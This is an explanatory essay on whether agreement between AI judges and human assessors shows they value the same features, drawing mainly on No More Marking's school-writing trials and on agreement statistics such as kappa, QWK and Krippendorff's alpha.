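# Agreement between AI and human judges as evidence that they value the same features

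## What is the argument from agreement to shared criteria?

Essays, stories, research papers and chatbot answers have no answer key, so someone has to judge their quality. Human assessors, such as teachers, examiners, reviewers and paid raters, have traditionally done this. Schools, researchers and technology companies now also use AI judges, usually large language models, to score a piece of work or choose the better of two. They mostly test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human assessors. When it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, many conclude that it values the same features of the work that people value.

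No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for around 2,500 schools, draws this conclusion openly. Its director of education and its chief executive, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, report that two humans choose the same piece of creative writing as the better of a pair about 85% of the time. Their AI judges choose the same piece as a human 82–83% of the time, a figure that draws on No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, which covers 133,983 decisions by teachers. Christodoulou and Wheadon take the closeness of the two numbers to suggest that, broadly, the AI "is valuing the same things in children's writing that we are". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

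1. Two human assessors choose the same piece in about 85% of pairs.
2. An AI judge and a human assessor choose the same piece in 82–83% of pairs.
3. Judges with different criteria would agree clearly less often than that.
4. So the AI judge and the human assessors have broadly the same criteria.

A criterion here is a feature of the work, such as length, spelling or quality of argument, that a judge counts for or against it. Christodoulou and Wheadon give the two percentages and the conclusion. They don't state the premise about judges with different criteria, though the argument needs it. Agreement of 82% supports shared criteria only to the extent that it is more probable when criteria are shared than when they differ. If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the finding would multiply the odds in favour of shared criteria by nine. If they were 0.9 and 0.6, it would multiply the odds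 by only 1.5, which would make it weak evidence.

In 2025, No More Marking's *So, can AI assess writing?* conceded that an AI system could reach 80% agreement while "making its decisions using very different values than humans". Its example was an older essay-marking program that rewarded the same paragraph repeated 37 times because it based its marks on length. To address this, the company looked at cases where the AI and human judges disagreed. A judge with very different criteria should make some absurd errors and be easy to trick, and the company found no sign of either. This is a better argument than the agreement rate alone, though it rests on the company's own reading of a sample of cases.

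Using the human baseline of 85% agreement as the standard for the AI judge assumes that the human assessors share criteria with each other. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, point to earlier work in which experts valued different aspects of students' essays, such as addressing the question, covering the content or developing an argument. If people with different priorities can still agree 85% of the time, then that level of agreement does not show that they share criteria.

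### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

To use a large language model as a judge, someone writes instructions that describe the task and often the criteria, adds the work to be judged, and asks for a verdict in a fixed form. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of AI judges for chatbot answers, describes the common arrangements. In pairwise comparison, the model receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and gives it a score. With either method, the user can add a reference solution, which helps with mathematics and other questions that have a right answer.

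Small details of the setup can change an AI judge's verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, pairs of very similar answers and swapped their order. It gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Their remedy was to run each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won twice.

No More Marking worked with schools on prompts that tell the AI to reward the aspects of writing teachers value, so some resemblance between its verdicts and the teachers' is by design. However, nobody can simply look up whether the model really applies those criteria. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, contrasts language models with older marking programs whose designers chose the features to count. For language models, the paper lists whether marks rest on relevant features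 as "Unknown – must be investigated". Agreement has become so important in large part because anyone with a set of human verdicts can calculate it without knowing what happens inside the model.

### From choices to a scale

No More Marking first asked language models to mark single pieces of writing, and the models made baffling errors. It then switched to comparative judgement, the method it already used with teachers. Judges choose the better of two pieces, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. The method goes back to the American psychometrician Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. It assumes that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate one. It also removes differences in severity between markers, since a harsh marker and a lenient one both have to choose one of the two pieces.

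The statistical model is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every piece a score $v$ and links scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{v_A - v_B}}{1 + e^{v_A - v_B}}$$

Jones and Davies give a fictional example with three students. Student A scores 1.65, student B scores −0.72 and student C scores 1.54. The gap between A and B is 2.37, so a judge should prefer A's work with probability 0.91. The gap between A and C is only 0.11, so the probability falls to 0.53. Two assessors who choose independently with these probabilities will agree on A and B about 84% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²), and on A and C about 50% of the time. How often judges agree therefore depends heavily on which pairs they see, even when they have the same scale in mind.

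In practice the scores are unknown, so a computer estimates them from each piece's wins and losses, adjusting them until they make the observed choices as probable as possible. Judges do not have to compare every possible pair. A thousand essays form 499,500 pairs, but a common guideline is ten comparisons per essay, or 10,000 in all. Since each comparison involves two essays, each essay appears about twenty times. This matches No More Marking's recommendation that AI judges see each piece eighteen times on average and teachers see it twice.

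The model scores each piece by how reliably it wins, and nothing in the formula refers to ideas, spelling or length. The choices of a judge who looked only at word count would produce an equally tidy scale. Because AI judges made nine tenths of the choices, the final scores mostly reflect whatever criteria those judges have.

### Same verdicts, same weights, same reasons

The phrase "valuing the same features" can be used for claims of quite different strength. Christodoulou and Wheadon say that the AI judges reward the same qualities as humans, but they also make the stronger claim that the AI is "successfully reproducing human values".

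In its weakest sense, the phrase means that the AI judge gives the same verdicts as human assessors. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which their verdicts match, measures this directly. The only inference needed is that they will also agree on similar pieces judged later.

On a stronger reading, two judges share criteria when they give the same features similar weight. The weight of a feature is how much a verdict changes when that feature changes and the others do not. Suppose a teacher scores stories as four times the quality of ideas plus the length, each rated from 0 to 10, while an AI judge scores them as the quality of ideas plus four times the length. Both prefer a story rated 8 on both features to one rated 5 on both. But if a short story has good ideas (8 for ideas, 3 for length) and a long one has few (3 and 8), the teacher prefers the short one by 35 points to 20, and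 the AI judge prefers the long one by the same margin. A claim about weights therefore covers cases like this second pair, which may not appear in the sample.

The most ambitious reading is that AI and human judges value the same features for the same reasons. A teacher may mark down missing full stops because they make a reader stumble. Christodoulou wants to keep humans involved in marking because students should "learn to write in ways that other humans appreciate". An AI judge could give full stops the same weight because its instructions mention punctuation, or because of some regularity in its training data. Neither counting verdicts nor experimenting with edited essays can distinguish these possibilities. Most of the available evidence is about how much weight judges give each feature, which researchers can study by altering one feature of a text or by relating measured features to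 verdicts.

Human judges do not always follow their own criteria. When No More Marking reviewed its largest disagreements between AI and human judges, it found that some arose because teachers had clicked the wrong button. In others, poor handwriting had put the teacher off, and some of these teachers accepted on review that the AI was probably right. Handwriting had affected their verdicts, although they did not think it should. So "what humans value" might mean the features that affect their verdicts or the features they would defend on reflection, and an AI judge could match one set but not the other. Williamson distinguishes between replicating human marking, flaws included, and improving on it, and notes that the evidence needed depends on which of these the marking system is meant to do.

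### Reliability and validity

Assessment specialists describe part of this problem with two older terms, reliability and validity. Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same work give the same result. Validity is how far a score measures what its users intend it to measure. A program that counts words is perfectly reliable because it gives an essay the same number every time. But it has little validity as a measure of writing quality, even if it often agrees with the teacher in a class where the better writers also write more. Christodoulou and Wheadon make the same point with essay length, and with a ten-word spelling test that markers will score identically but that covers only a small part of what it takes to write well.

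The 85% agreement between humans measures reliability. The argument uses it as the benchmark for a conclusion about validity, which follows only if the human verdicts are valid and the AI judge matches them for relevant reasons. Williamson reports that research and industry guidance both treat agreement with human marks as insufficient on its own.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of AI reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases, shows that AI judges can agree with each other without agreeing closely with humans. When rating how comprehensive the reasoning was, three AI judges had an agreement coefficient of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for three human annotators. Yet each AI judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the average human rating, at 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the AI judges were consistent with a pattern common to the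 models and not with human judgement. This conclusion calls for some caution because the human annotators barely agreed among themselves, which makes their average rating a weak standard for assessing the AI judges.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, offer a sharper test of validity, under which a judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and change it when an edit alters that quality. They compare a judge that meets only the first condition to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They also prove that meeting one condition does not guarantee meeting the other, so research showing that a judge ignores irrelevant changes would not show that it notices relevant ones.

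### Where people use the argument

The argument is most explicit in school marking. No More Marking has assessed about 500,000 pieces of writing with a blend of human and AI judgement since 2025, and its guide for parents repeats the argument that consistent agreement between human and AI judges "suggests they are evaluating similar qualities". An AI system is not allowed to be the sole marker for qualifications that Ofqual regulates, such as GCSEs and A levels.

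Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, built an Automated Reviewer that combines five AI-written reviews into a decision to accept or reject a machine-learning paper. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on papers that a conference had accepted and on papers that it had rejected. On papers from 2025 it reached 0.66. Human reviewers had also reached 0.66 in a 2021 experiment on the consistency of reviewing at another conference. Yamada and colleagues conclude that the system can replicate the collective judgement of reviewers "with high fidelity", but the error rates are evidence against this. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. For the human reviewers the figures were 17% and 52%. This doesn't prove that their criteria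 differ, since both might look for the same features but apply different thresholds for acceptance. It does show that two judges can have the same balanced accuracy while making very different errors.

Some uses of AI judgments don't require the AI to share human judges' criteria. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes that conferences use AI comparisons and a Bradley–Terry ranking to decide which papers should get additional reviews. A rough ordering is enough for this, whichever features the AI used to produce it.

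Developers of AI models also point to the human baseline when they use AI judges to test new systems. Excluding ties, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on chatbot answers 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work tasks, reports 66% agreement between its automated grader and human experts, and 71% between pairs of experts. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) states that comparable agreement "supports using the judges to score the benchmark at scale". These claims are mostly about verdicts. Agreement on verdicts may be enough for scoring a benchmark, provided that later models' answers resemble those on which the developers checked the judge.

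Whether an AI judge values the same features as people matters more when the judge is used to train a model. Chatbot companies ask users which of two responses they prefer and use the choices to improve the model, and an AI judge can make those choices instead. The model then learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, including any feature the judge weights more heavily than people would. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) notes that training depends on individual judgements as well as aggregate agreement, and that the usual comparisons with human ratings reveal less about whether people and AI judges find the same cases difficult.

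## What did the trials with school writing find?

In January 2025, No More Marking's *Superintelligent judges* reported that a language model changed 23% of its choices when the two stories it was comparing swapped places, and concluded that people would have to keep judging. The company changed its mind after a large trial a few weeks later.

In that trial, 5,251 pupils in Year 7 (aged 11 and 12) at 44 secondary schools wrote a short non-fiction piece about improving the environment. Teachers made 3,640 choices between pairs of pieces, and No More Marking found that the AI agreed with 81% of them. In the previous Year 7 assessment, which had only human judges, the judges agreed with each other 87% of the time. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment* reports that the AI made every decision twice to counter the effect of the order of the pieces.

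No More Marking has since reported similar figures for a Year 6 trial, in *Can AI assist the Comparative Judgement of primary writing?*, and for a much larger assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing. It has also published results for history essays, in *Updates from our AI assessment projects*, and for a single English class, in *An AI marking case study*.

| Assessment | Pieces of work | Human decisions | Agreement with the AI |
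|---|---|---|---|
| Year 7 non-fiction, 44 schools | 5,251 | 3,640 | 81% |
| Year 6 redrafts, 73 schools | 3,851 | 3,825 | 82% |
| Years 7–9 writing, 177 schools | about 70,000 | 133,983 | 83% |
| History essays, 25 schools | just over 4,000 | – | 77% |
| One Year 9 English class | 26 | 26 | 62% |

The results for large writing assessments are very consistent. The low figure for the single class comes from one teacher's 26 decisions, so chance alone could easily move it by ten percentage points. The company attributes the low figure to the pupils being close in ability, which makes many pairs hard to separate. That is plausible, but the combined judgements had a reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The AI made nine tenths of those judgements, so its ordering was fairly consistent, yet the teacher's choices matched the order only 62% of the time. This could happen if the AI applied steady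 criteria that the teacher only partly shared, though 26 decisions are too few to tell.

### What the percentages compare

"The AI agreed with 83% of decisions" means that 83% of the teachers' decisions matched the final scores, not that a teacher and an AI judge chose the same piece from the same pair 83% of the time. No More Marking explained the method when a reader asked. The company first combines all the human and AI judgements into one scale. It calls a piece's score on this scale the "AI scaled score" because AI judges made most of the judgements. It then checks each human decision and counts an agreement if the teacher chose the piece that ended up with the higher score.

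The 82% agreement rate compares one teacher's choice with the combined result of many AI verdicts. In the Year 6 trial, the AI made 46,844 decisions about 3,851 pieces. Each piece appeared in about 24 AI comparisons but only two human ones. Combining the AI's verdicts removes most of its random errors but not the teacher's. A single AI verdict would probably match a teacher's choice less than 82% of the time.

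The company also checks the teachers' choices against a scale that those choices help to build, which biases the result towards agreement. The effect should be small when AI judges see each piece 18 times or more and teachers see it twice. It may have been larger in the assessment of 70,000 pieces. Under the company's advice, teachers would have made about one decision per piece. They made nearly twice as many, so some schools probably relied more on human judges, and the "AI" scores of pupils at those schools contain more of the teachers' own verdicts.

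None of the trial reports explains how the company calculated the human baselines of 85% and 87%. It might have asked two teachers to judge the same pair, or it might have compared each teacher's choice with a scale built from all the teachers' choices, as it did with the AI's choices. The second method seems more likely, because 5,251 pieces form almost 13.8 million pairs, so two teachers would rarely see the same pair unless someone arranged it.

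If the company used the second method, the two percentages are roughly comparable, and the AI falls a few points short of the teachers. If it used the first, the comparison makes the AI look better than it is. As in the earlier example of students A and B, two assessors who each pick the better piece 91% of the time agree with each other only 84% of the time, but each would agree with a perfect scale 91% of the time. An AI scale that shared the teachers' criteria should then score above the human baseline, but this one scored below it.

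The baseline also comes from different pieces of writing. The 87% comes from an earlier Year 7 assessment, and the 85% is a typical figure for many assessments. Christodoulou and Wheadon apply the 85% to creative writing, but the AI's 83% comes from Years 7 to 9, and the No More Marking website describes the company's secondary-school tasks as persuasive essays, so the two figures may be for different kinds of writing. Because agreement depends on how far apart the pieces are in quality, a gap of two or three points between different sets of work is hard to interpret. A better comparison would have two teachers and an AI judge assess the same pairs and count each AI verdict separately.

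### How large the disagreements were

Because the company has itself warned about "very different values", it puts more weight on the size of the disagreements than on the headline agreement rate. After the Year 6 trial, it remarked that 82% is "easier than you think" to reach. It measures each disagreement by the gap between the two pieces' scores, on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of about 40. In one example from No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?*, a teacher preferred a piece scoring 643 to one scoring 644, which hardly counts as a disagreement.

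In the largest assessment, teachers and the AI scale disagreed 22,913 times. The gap was 15 points or less in half of these disagreements, 45 or less in 90%, and 67 or less in 97%. Only 324 had a gap above 80 points, or two standard deviations, which is 1.4% of the disagreements and 0.24% of all the teachers' decisions. The gaps in the Year 6 trial were somewhat larger. Half were under 21 points, and 21 of the 707 disagreements had a gap above 80.

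Most of this pattern follows from the agreement rate, although in the first trial the company called the pattern more significant than the rate. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40, that judges see random pairs, and that teachers' preferences correlate with the scores just strongly enough to produce 83% agreement. Half of the disagreements would then be on pairs whose scores differ by about 15 points or less, and 90% on pairs that differ by about 40 or less, which are almost the figures the company found. The calculation doesn't depend on why teachers and the scale differ, so random slips and different criteria could both produce the same pattern.

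A judge that only counted words would agree with teachers on about 70% of pairs if the difference in length between two pieces had a correlation of 0.6 with teachers' preferences. Half of its disagreements would be over pieces scored within 25 points of each other, so it too would disagree mostly about pieces with similar scores. But in 133,983 decisions it would also produce about 1,900 disagreements over pieces more than 80 points apart, compared with the 324 that the company found. It would need a correlation of about 0.86 to reach 83% agreement.

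The trials are therefore good evidence against a judge that depends on length alone, unless length follows teachers' preferences very closely. They are much weaker evidence against a judge that gives length, or spelling, somewhat more weight than teachers do. Such a judge could reach 83% agreement, and its disagreements would then look much like those in the trials.

The calculation fits the very large disagreements less well. It predicts about 50 disagreements of more than 80 points, but the company found 324. Something other than ordinary differences of opinion probably caused many of these.

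### Who was wrong in the largest disagreements?

After the first trial, the company reviewed the ten largest disagreements and attributed all of them to human error. It also reviewed the large disagreements in later assessments and asked schools to do the same. In mid-2025 it said it had "not found one AI howler". No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (February 2026) repeated that the company knew of no major disagreement in which the AI had judged wrongly.

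By March 2026 No More Marking had softened its position a little. *What to do if you spot an AI error*, its help page for schools, puts the larger disagreements at 0.5–1% of decisions and attributes most of them to people, but a small number to AI misjudgements. These typically involve unusual work, such as a very short response to an essay task. A more common problem is that the AI sometimes improves the writing when it converts handwriting to typed text before the judging, which gives the pupil too high a score. For this reason the company does not use AI judges for Year 1, when pupils are five or six.

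A judge that only counted words would probably fail this review. In a large assessment, it would rate some long, poor pieces far above short, good ones, and the teachers who had chosen the short ones would stand by their decisions. The trials found no such cases, which is their best evidence that the AI judges don't depend on one crude feature.

Still, No More Marking's accounts contain no sign that the reviewers were blind to which verdict was the AI's. Schools receive a list of human–AI disagreements in order of size. In *Can AI solve handwriting bias?*, a teacher looked again at a pair she had judged and conceded that the handwriting had influenced her too much. A teacher who knows that a system has flagged her choice may be readier to find fault with it, and a company that sells the system may be readier to accept the AI's verdict. A simple remedy would be to show the pairs to new teachers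 without either verdict, and to mix in some pairs on which the first teacher and the AI had agreed.

The method also makes human error the likely explanation for the most extreme cases. Teachers take about half a minute over each decision, and one wrong click can contradict a 100-point gap. If an AI judge makes a one-off mistake, the other verdicts on the same piece outweigh it. The list can therefore reveal a teacher's random slips and the AI's repeated errors, but it rarely reveals the AI's random slips.

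Moderate differences in criteria would appear further down the list, in pairs that sensible teachers could disagree about. The company has found "a few smaller disagreements" in which it thinks the AI erred, and expects to fix them by adjusting the instructions. It has not reported whether these cases have anything in common. If the AI usually chose the longer or better-spelled piece in them, that would suggest it weighs those features differently from the teachers, which a review of the ten largest disagreements would miss.

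Two of No More Marking's practices may also make agreement less informative in future. Its *Monitoring AI Agreement* (2025) advises schools to monitor the quality of each teacher's judging by how often the teacher agrees with the AI. Teachers who know this have a reason to pick the piece they expect the AI to pick. Teachers can now also switch from the handwritten page to the AI's transcription while they judge. This helps with bad handwriting, but if the transcription has mistakenly improved a pupil's work, the teacher and the AI judge may both reward the improvement.

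### Do the scores hold up over time?

For its remaining evidence, the company compared pupils' scores from one assessment to the next. Of the pupils in the first trial, 2,297 had taken a similar assessment the previous September. Their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. A year earlier, the company had found a correlation of 0.58 between assessments in September and May. It took the new figure as reassurance that the AI was not judging "some strange dimension of writing ability".

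The higher correlation does not show that the AI judged better than people. The trial took place in the first months of 2025, so these pupils had less time to change rank than pupils whose assessments were eight months apart. More fundamentally, a judge can raise this correlation by responding to anything stable about a pupil. Children who write a lot in September probably write a lot in February, so a judge that only counted words would also produce a positive correlation, though perhaps a lower one. Even a flawed judge can do fairly well on this measure. When the company asked AI to mark single pieces, a method it later dropped, the scores still had a correlation of 0.5 with pupils' other results, while human comparative judgement routinely reaches 0.7 or more.

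A Year 3 assessment of pupils aged seven and eight, held in the autumn of 2025, provides a better test. Almost half of the schools chose to use AI judges, and the rest used only teachers. About 23,000 of the pupils had taken a Year 2 assessment in February that only humans judged, so the company could check how well each group's new scores correlated with the earlier ones. Both correlations were high, and Christodoulou and Wheadon describe them as "remarkably similar".

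AI judges had no part in the February scores, so this result avoids the circularity in the agreement rate. The human-judged group may even have had an advantage. If teachers marked a child down for untidy handwriting in Year 2, other teachers might well do so again in Year 3, while an AI judge working from a transcription would not see the handwriting. A judge that only counted words would match the result only if length predicted a teacher's verdict about as well as another teacher's verdict did. That seems unlikely for secondary pupils but is harder to rule out for seven-year-olds, many of whom struggle to write more than a few sentences.

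Schools chose which group to join, so those with AI judges may have differed from the others in ways that affect the correlations. Both groups had a mean score of 493, which suggests that they were judged to a similar standard but doesn't show that the judges used the same criteria, because two judges can rank pupils in different orders and still produce the same average. The standard deviation was 39 in the AI-judged group and 46 in the other, so the AI group had fewer very high and very low scores. The company is not sure why. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* found a similar bunching towards the middle when it tested other AI systems on university work, and also found that they were too sensitive to length.

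Christodoulou and Wheadon also point to how writing develops with age. Earlier research had found that children's writing improves quickly at first and then more slowly. When AI judges assessed pupils in Years 2 to 6 at Australian schools, the average scores followed this curve almost perfectly. Christodoulou and Wheadon add that teachers, not AI, judged the Year 1 pupils at the start of the curve.

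This is the company's weakest evidence about criteria. Older children write longer pieces, spell better and know more words, so a judge that looked at only one of these features would also see improvement with age. It is uncertain whether word counts would level off in the same way, though a fixed time limit would tend to make them do so. The curve also shows averages for whole year groups, and a judge could get those right but still rank the children within each year very differently from their teachers.

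### What word counts could settle

No More Marking accepts that length correlates with quality, but its *What do you prefer* warns that a marking system that rewards length will encourage pupils to write "reams of gobbledegook". Experienced examiners notice length too. In a 2018 Ofqual study that the company quotes, one examiner described recognising a typical 5-out-of-8 answer, without reading a word, from its two and a half sides of readable writing in paragraphs.

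Yet none of the company's reports on its AI judges gives word counts. The company could easily produce them, because the AI has already typed out every handwritten piece that it judges. It could report how often teachers chose the longer piece of a pair, how often the AI did, and how often a rule of always choosing the longer piece would have agreed with the teachers. The AI's 83% agreement would be impressive if that rule reached 65%, but it would be very weak evidence of the AI's criteria if the rule reached 80%. In related work on ordinary exam scripts, *How much do I need to write to get top marks?* estimated word counts from images of handwritten GCSE English Literature essays and compared them with the grades.

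### Independent checks and later results

No More Marking sells these assessments to schools and advertises the 82–83% agreement rate on its website. It also carried out all the analyses of its AI judges described here. Schools Week's article on the first trial relied on the company's account. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* cites independent research, including work by Ofqual, but that research is about comparative judgement by people. No independent evaluation of the company's AI judges seems to have appeared by December 2026.

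To its credit, the company has published its early failures and the gaps in its work. In April 2026 Christodoulou and Wheadon wrote that, among other things, they still needed to compare AI writing scores with tests of reading and mathematics, and to find out whether teaching changes once schools know that an AI is judging.

The main new work since then is a system for GCSE mock exams. No More Marking's *Solving GCSE mocks with Comparative Judgement* describes a pilot with 14 secondary schools in the summer of 2026. AI judges first put the pupils' answers on a scale. Teachers then marked a sample with the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI-based marks. This improves on the earlier reviews, in which teachers rechecked choices that the system had flagged.

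However, the company used the teachers' marks to adjust the AI scores and bring the two closer together, so a close match afterwards would be partly a result of the adjustment. A fairer test would compare the marks before the adjustment, or use answers that played no part in it. The company reports that heads of department found the final marks accurate, but gives no agreement rate. According to No More Marking's guide to the system, *Double Marker*, 50 schools signed up for a second pilot in the autumn of 2026, with another assessment to follow in January.

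## What does an agreement rate measure?

An agreement rate is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It doesn't account for how often they would have matched by chance or how hard the cases were, so researchers often report other statistics alongside it. Some of these add information, while others only rescale the same count.

### The main statistics

Suppose a teacher and an AI judge both grade the same 100 essays as low, middle or high:

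| | AI: low | AI: middle | AI: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: low | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Teacher: middle | 5 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Teacher: high | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

They give the same grade to 70 essays, so their raw agreement $p_o$ is 0.70. Some matches would occur even if the AI handed out its grades at random. The teacher gives a low grade to 30% of the essays and the AI to 25%, so both would pick "low" for 7.5% of essays by luck. Adding 20% for "middle" and 7.5% for "high" gives an expected agreement $p_e$ of 0.35. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the judges achieve:

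$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.35}{1 - 0.35} = 0.54$$

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0.

Kappa treats every disagreement alike, whether the grades are one step apart or two. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a common statistic in research on essay marking, uses the square of the difference:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum (i-j)^2 \, O_{ij}}{\sum (i-j)^2 \, E_{ij}}$$

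Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of essays to which the teacher gives grade $i$ and the AI grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. In the example, 30 essays are one grade apart and none are two apart, so the top of the fraction is 0.30. By chance, 50% would be one grade apart and 15% two apart, so the bottom is 0.50 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.10, and QWK is 0.73. If ten of the 30 disagreements were two grades apart and each judge still gave each grade the same number of times, raw agreement and kappa would not change, but QWK would fall to 0.45.

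Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that would result from shuffling all the judges' grades together:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha works for any number of judges, even if some verdicts are missing, and the user chooses how to measure disagreement. In the example, alpha is 0.54 if all disagreements count equally, which matches kappa, and 0.73 if they count by squared difference, which matches QWK.

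Rank correlation depends only on how judges order the pieces. Spearman's version is an ordinary correlation calculated on ranks instead of marks. Kendall's version, $\tau$, is the share of pairs that both judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the example, Spearman's correlation is 0.73. It would still be 0.73 if the AI lowered every grade by one step, with an extra grade added below "low", but raw agreement would drop to 15% and QWK to 0.38.

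### Converting an agreement rate

In comparative judgement, chance agreement is 50% as long as the two pieces appear in random order. Kappa is then $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the agreement rate. The 83% agreement between teachers and the AI scale in the school trials gives a kappa of 0.66, and the 85% between teachers gives 0.70. These kappas add no information to the agreement rates, but they are a useful reminder that the baseline for those rates is 50%, not zero.

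An agreement rate on random pairs also corresponds to a correlation. Imagine that each judge has a private score for every piece, and that the two sets of scores follow normal distributions with a correlation of $r$. The judges agree on a pair when the same piece has the higher score for both. One can draw the two sets of scores as two arrows whose angle has a cosine of $r$, and a random pair as a random direction. The judges disagree when that direction points towards one arrow and away from the other, which happens with a probability equal to the angle divided by $\pi$. This gives:

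$$p = 1 - \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

| Agreement on random pairs | Kappa | Correlation $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 83% | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A correlation of 0.86 is high, but it leaves about a quarter of the variation in one judge's scores unexplained by the other's (1 − 0.86² = 0.26). The correlation can't show how much of that quarter comes from random inconsistency and how much from the judges using different criteria.

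### Easy pairs and close pairs

The conversion holds only for random pairs. If one judge's scores for two pieces are $g$ standard deviations apart, the probability that the other judge prefers the same piece is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,g}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two judges with a correlation of 0.86 and a scale with a standard deviation of 40 points, like No More Marking's. They agree on 62% of pairs that are 10 points apart, 88% of pairs that are 40 points apart and 99% of pairs that are 80 points apart. A test with 80 of the easiest pairs and 20 of the closest would report 92% agreement. With 20 easy pairs and 80 close ones, it would report 69%. The judges and their criteria are the same in both tests.

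A narrow range of quality also lowers agreement. Suppose each judge's score is a shared view of quality plus an individual deviation. If the pieces vary half as much in quality and the deviations stay the same size, the correlation between judges falls from 0.86 to 0.61 and agreement from 83% to 71%. An agreement rate from a mixed national sample is therefore not comparable to one from a class of similar pupils.

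An informal test on an essay contest shows how much the choice of pieces can affect agreement. In *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, the blogger philosophybear had two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, score 57 entries from a review contest that readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten had already voted on. Each model scored every essay in ten head-to-head matches, and philosophybear averaged the results. The AI ranking had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Four of the five finalists in the sample were in the AI's top five, and the other came 19th.

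Random scoring would put fewer than one finalist in the top five on average, so the models responded to something that correlated with readers' preferences. But the 57 essays were not a random sample of the contest. They included five finalists, two honourable mentions and 30 others from the top 50, but only 20 lower-ranked entries. The AI never scored the rest. If the contest had 100 lower-ranked entries and the AI overrated one in 20 of them, five weaker essays could compete with the finalists for the top five places, compared with one among the 20 it scored. The four-out-of-five result might therefore not hold if the AI scored every entry.

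The effect on the correlation is harder to predict. Including so many finalists adds easy contrasts with weak entries, but a limit of 8,000 words helped to exclude all the winners, which removes some of those easy contrasts. The order of the bottom 20 was unknown, so the test could not check how the AI ordered them. To allow for noise in the readers' votes, philosophybear raises the correlation to 0.80. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability of the human scores. With the stated assumptions of 32 readers per essay and a reliability of 0.5 for a single reader, it gives only 0.77.

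In a further run, philosophybear asked Opus to predict the readers' votes instead of judging quality. These predictions correlated at 0.82 with the readers' order, higher than Opus had achieved before, though the difference could be due to chance. They also favoured essays with stereotypically masculine content (a correlation of about 0.35), while the readers' votes showed no such pattern. The finding is exploratory and comes from a small sample, but it illustrates how an AI judge could match people more closely and still give weight to a feature that they ignore.

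### Lopsided verdicts and ties

Chance agreement rises when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example in which a human says yes to ten of 100 cases. An AI judge that says yes to five of those ten and no to everything else agrees with the human 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. A judge that always says no still agrees 90% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

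Real verdicts can be even more lopsided. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Command-A judge whether chatbot answers on matters such as finance were safe, first in English and then in translation into five languages. Its verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time, yet alpha was 0.09. Almost all the verdicts were the same, and the few exceptions rarely fell on the same answers in different languages. Alpha depends here on those exceptions, so it is a poor measure of how often the verdicts differ. The raw rate measures that directly, but a judge could score high on it without being able to recognise an unsafe answer.

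Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 AI judges across about 541,000 judgements. One of their tests used MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts had compared in pairs. The judges' raw agreement with the experts was 79–85%, but their kappas were only 0.38–0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates the judges' ability by 34 to 41 percentage points because it doesn't correct for chance.

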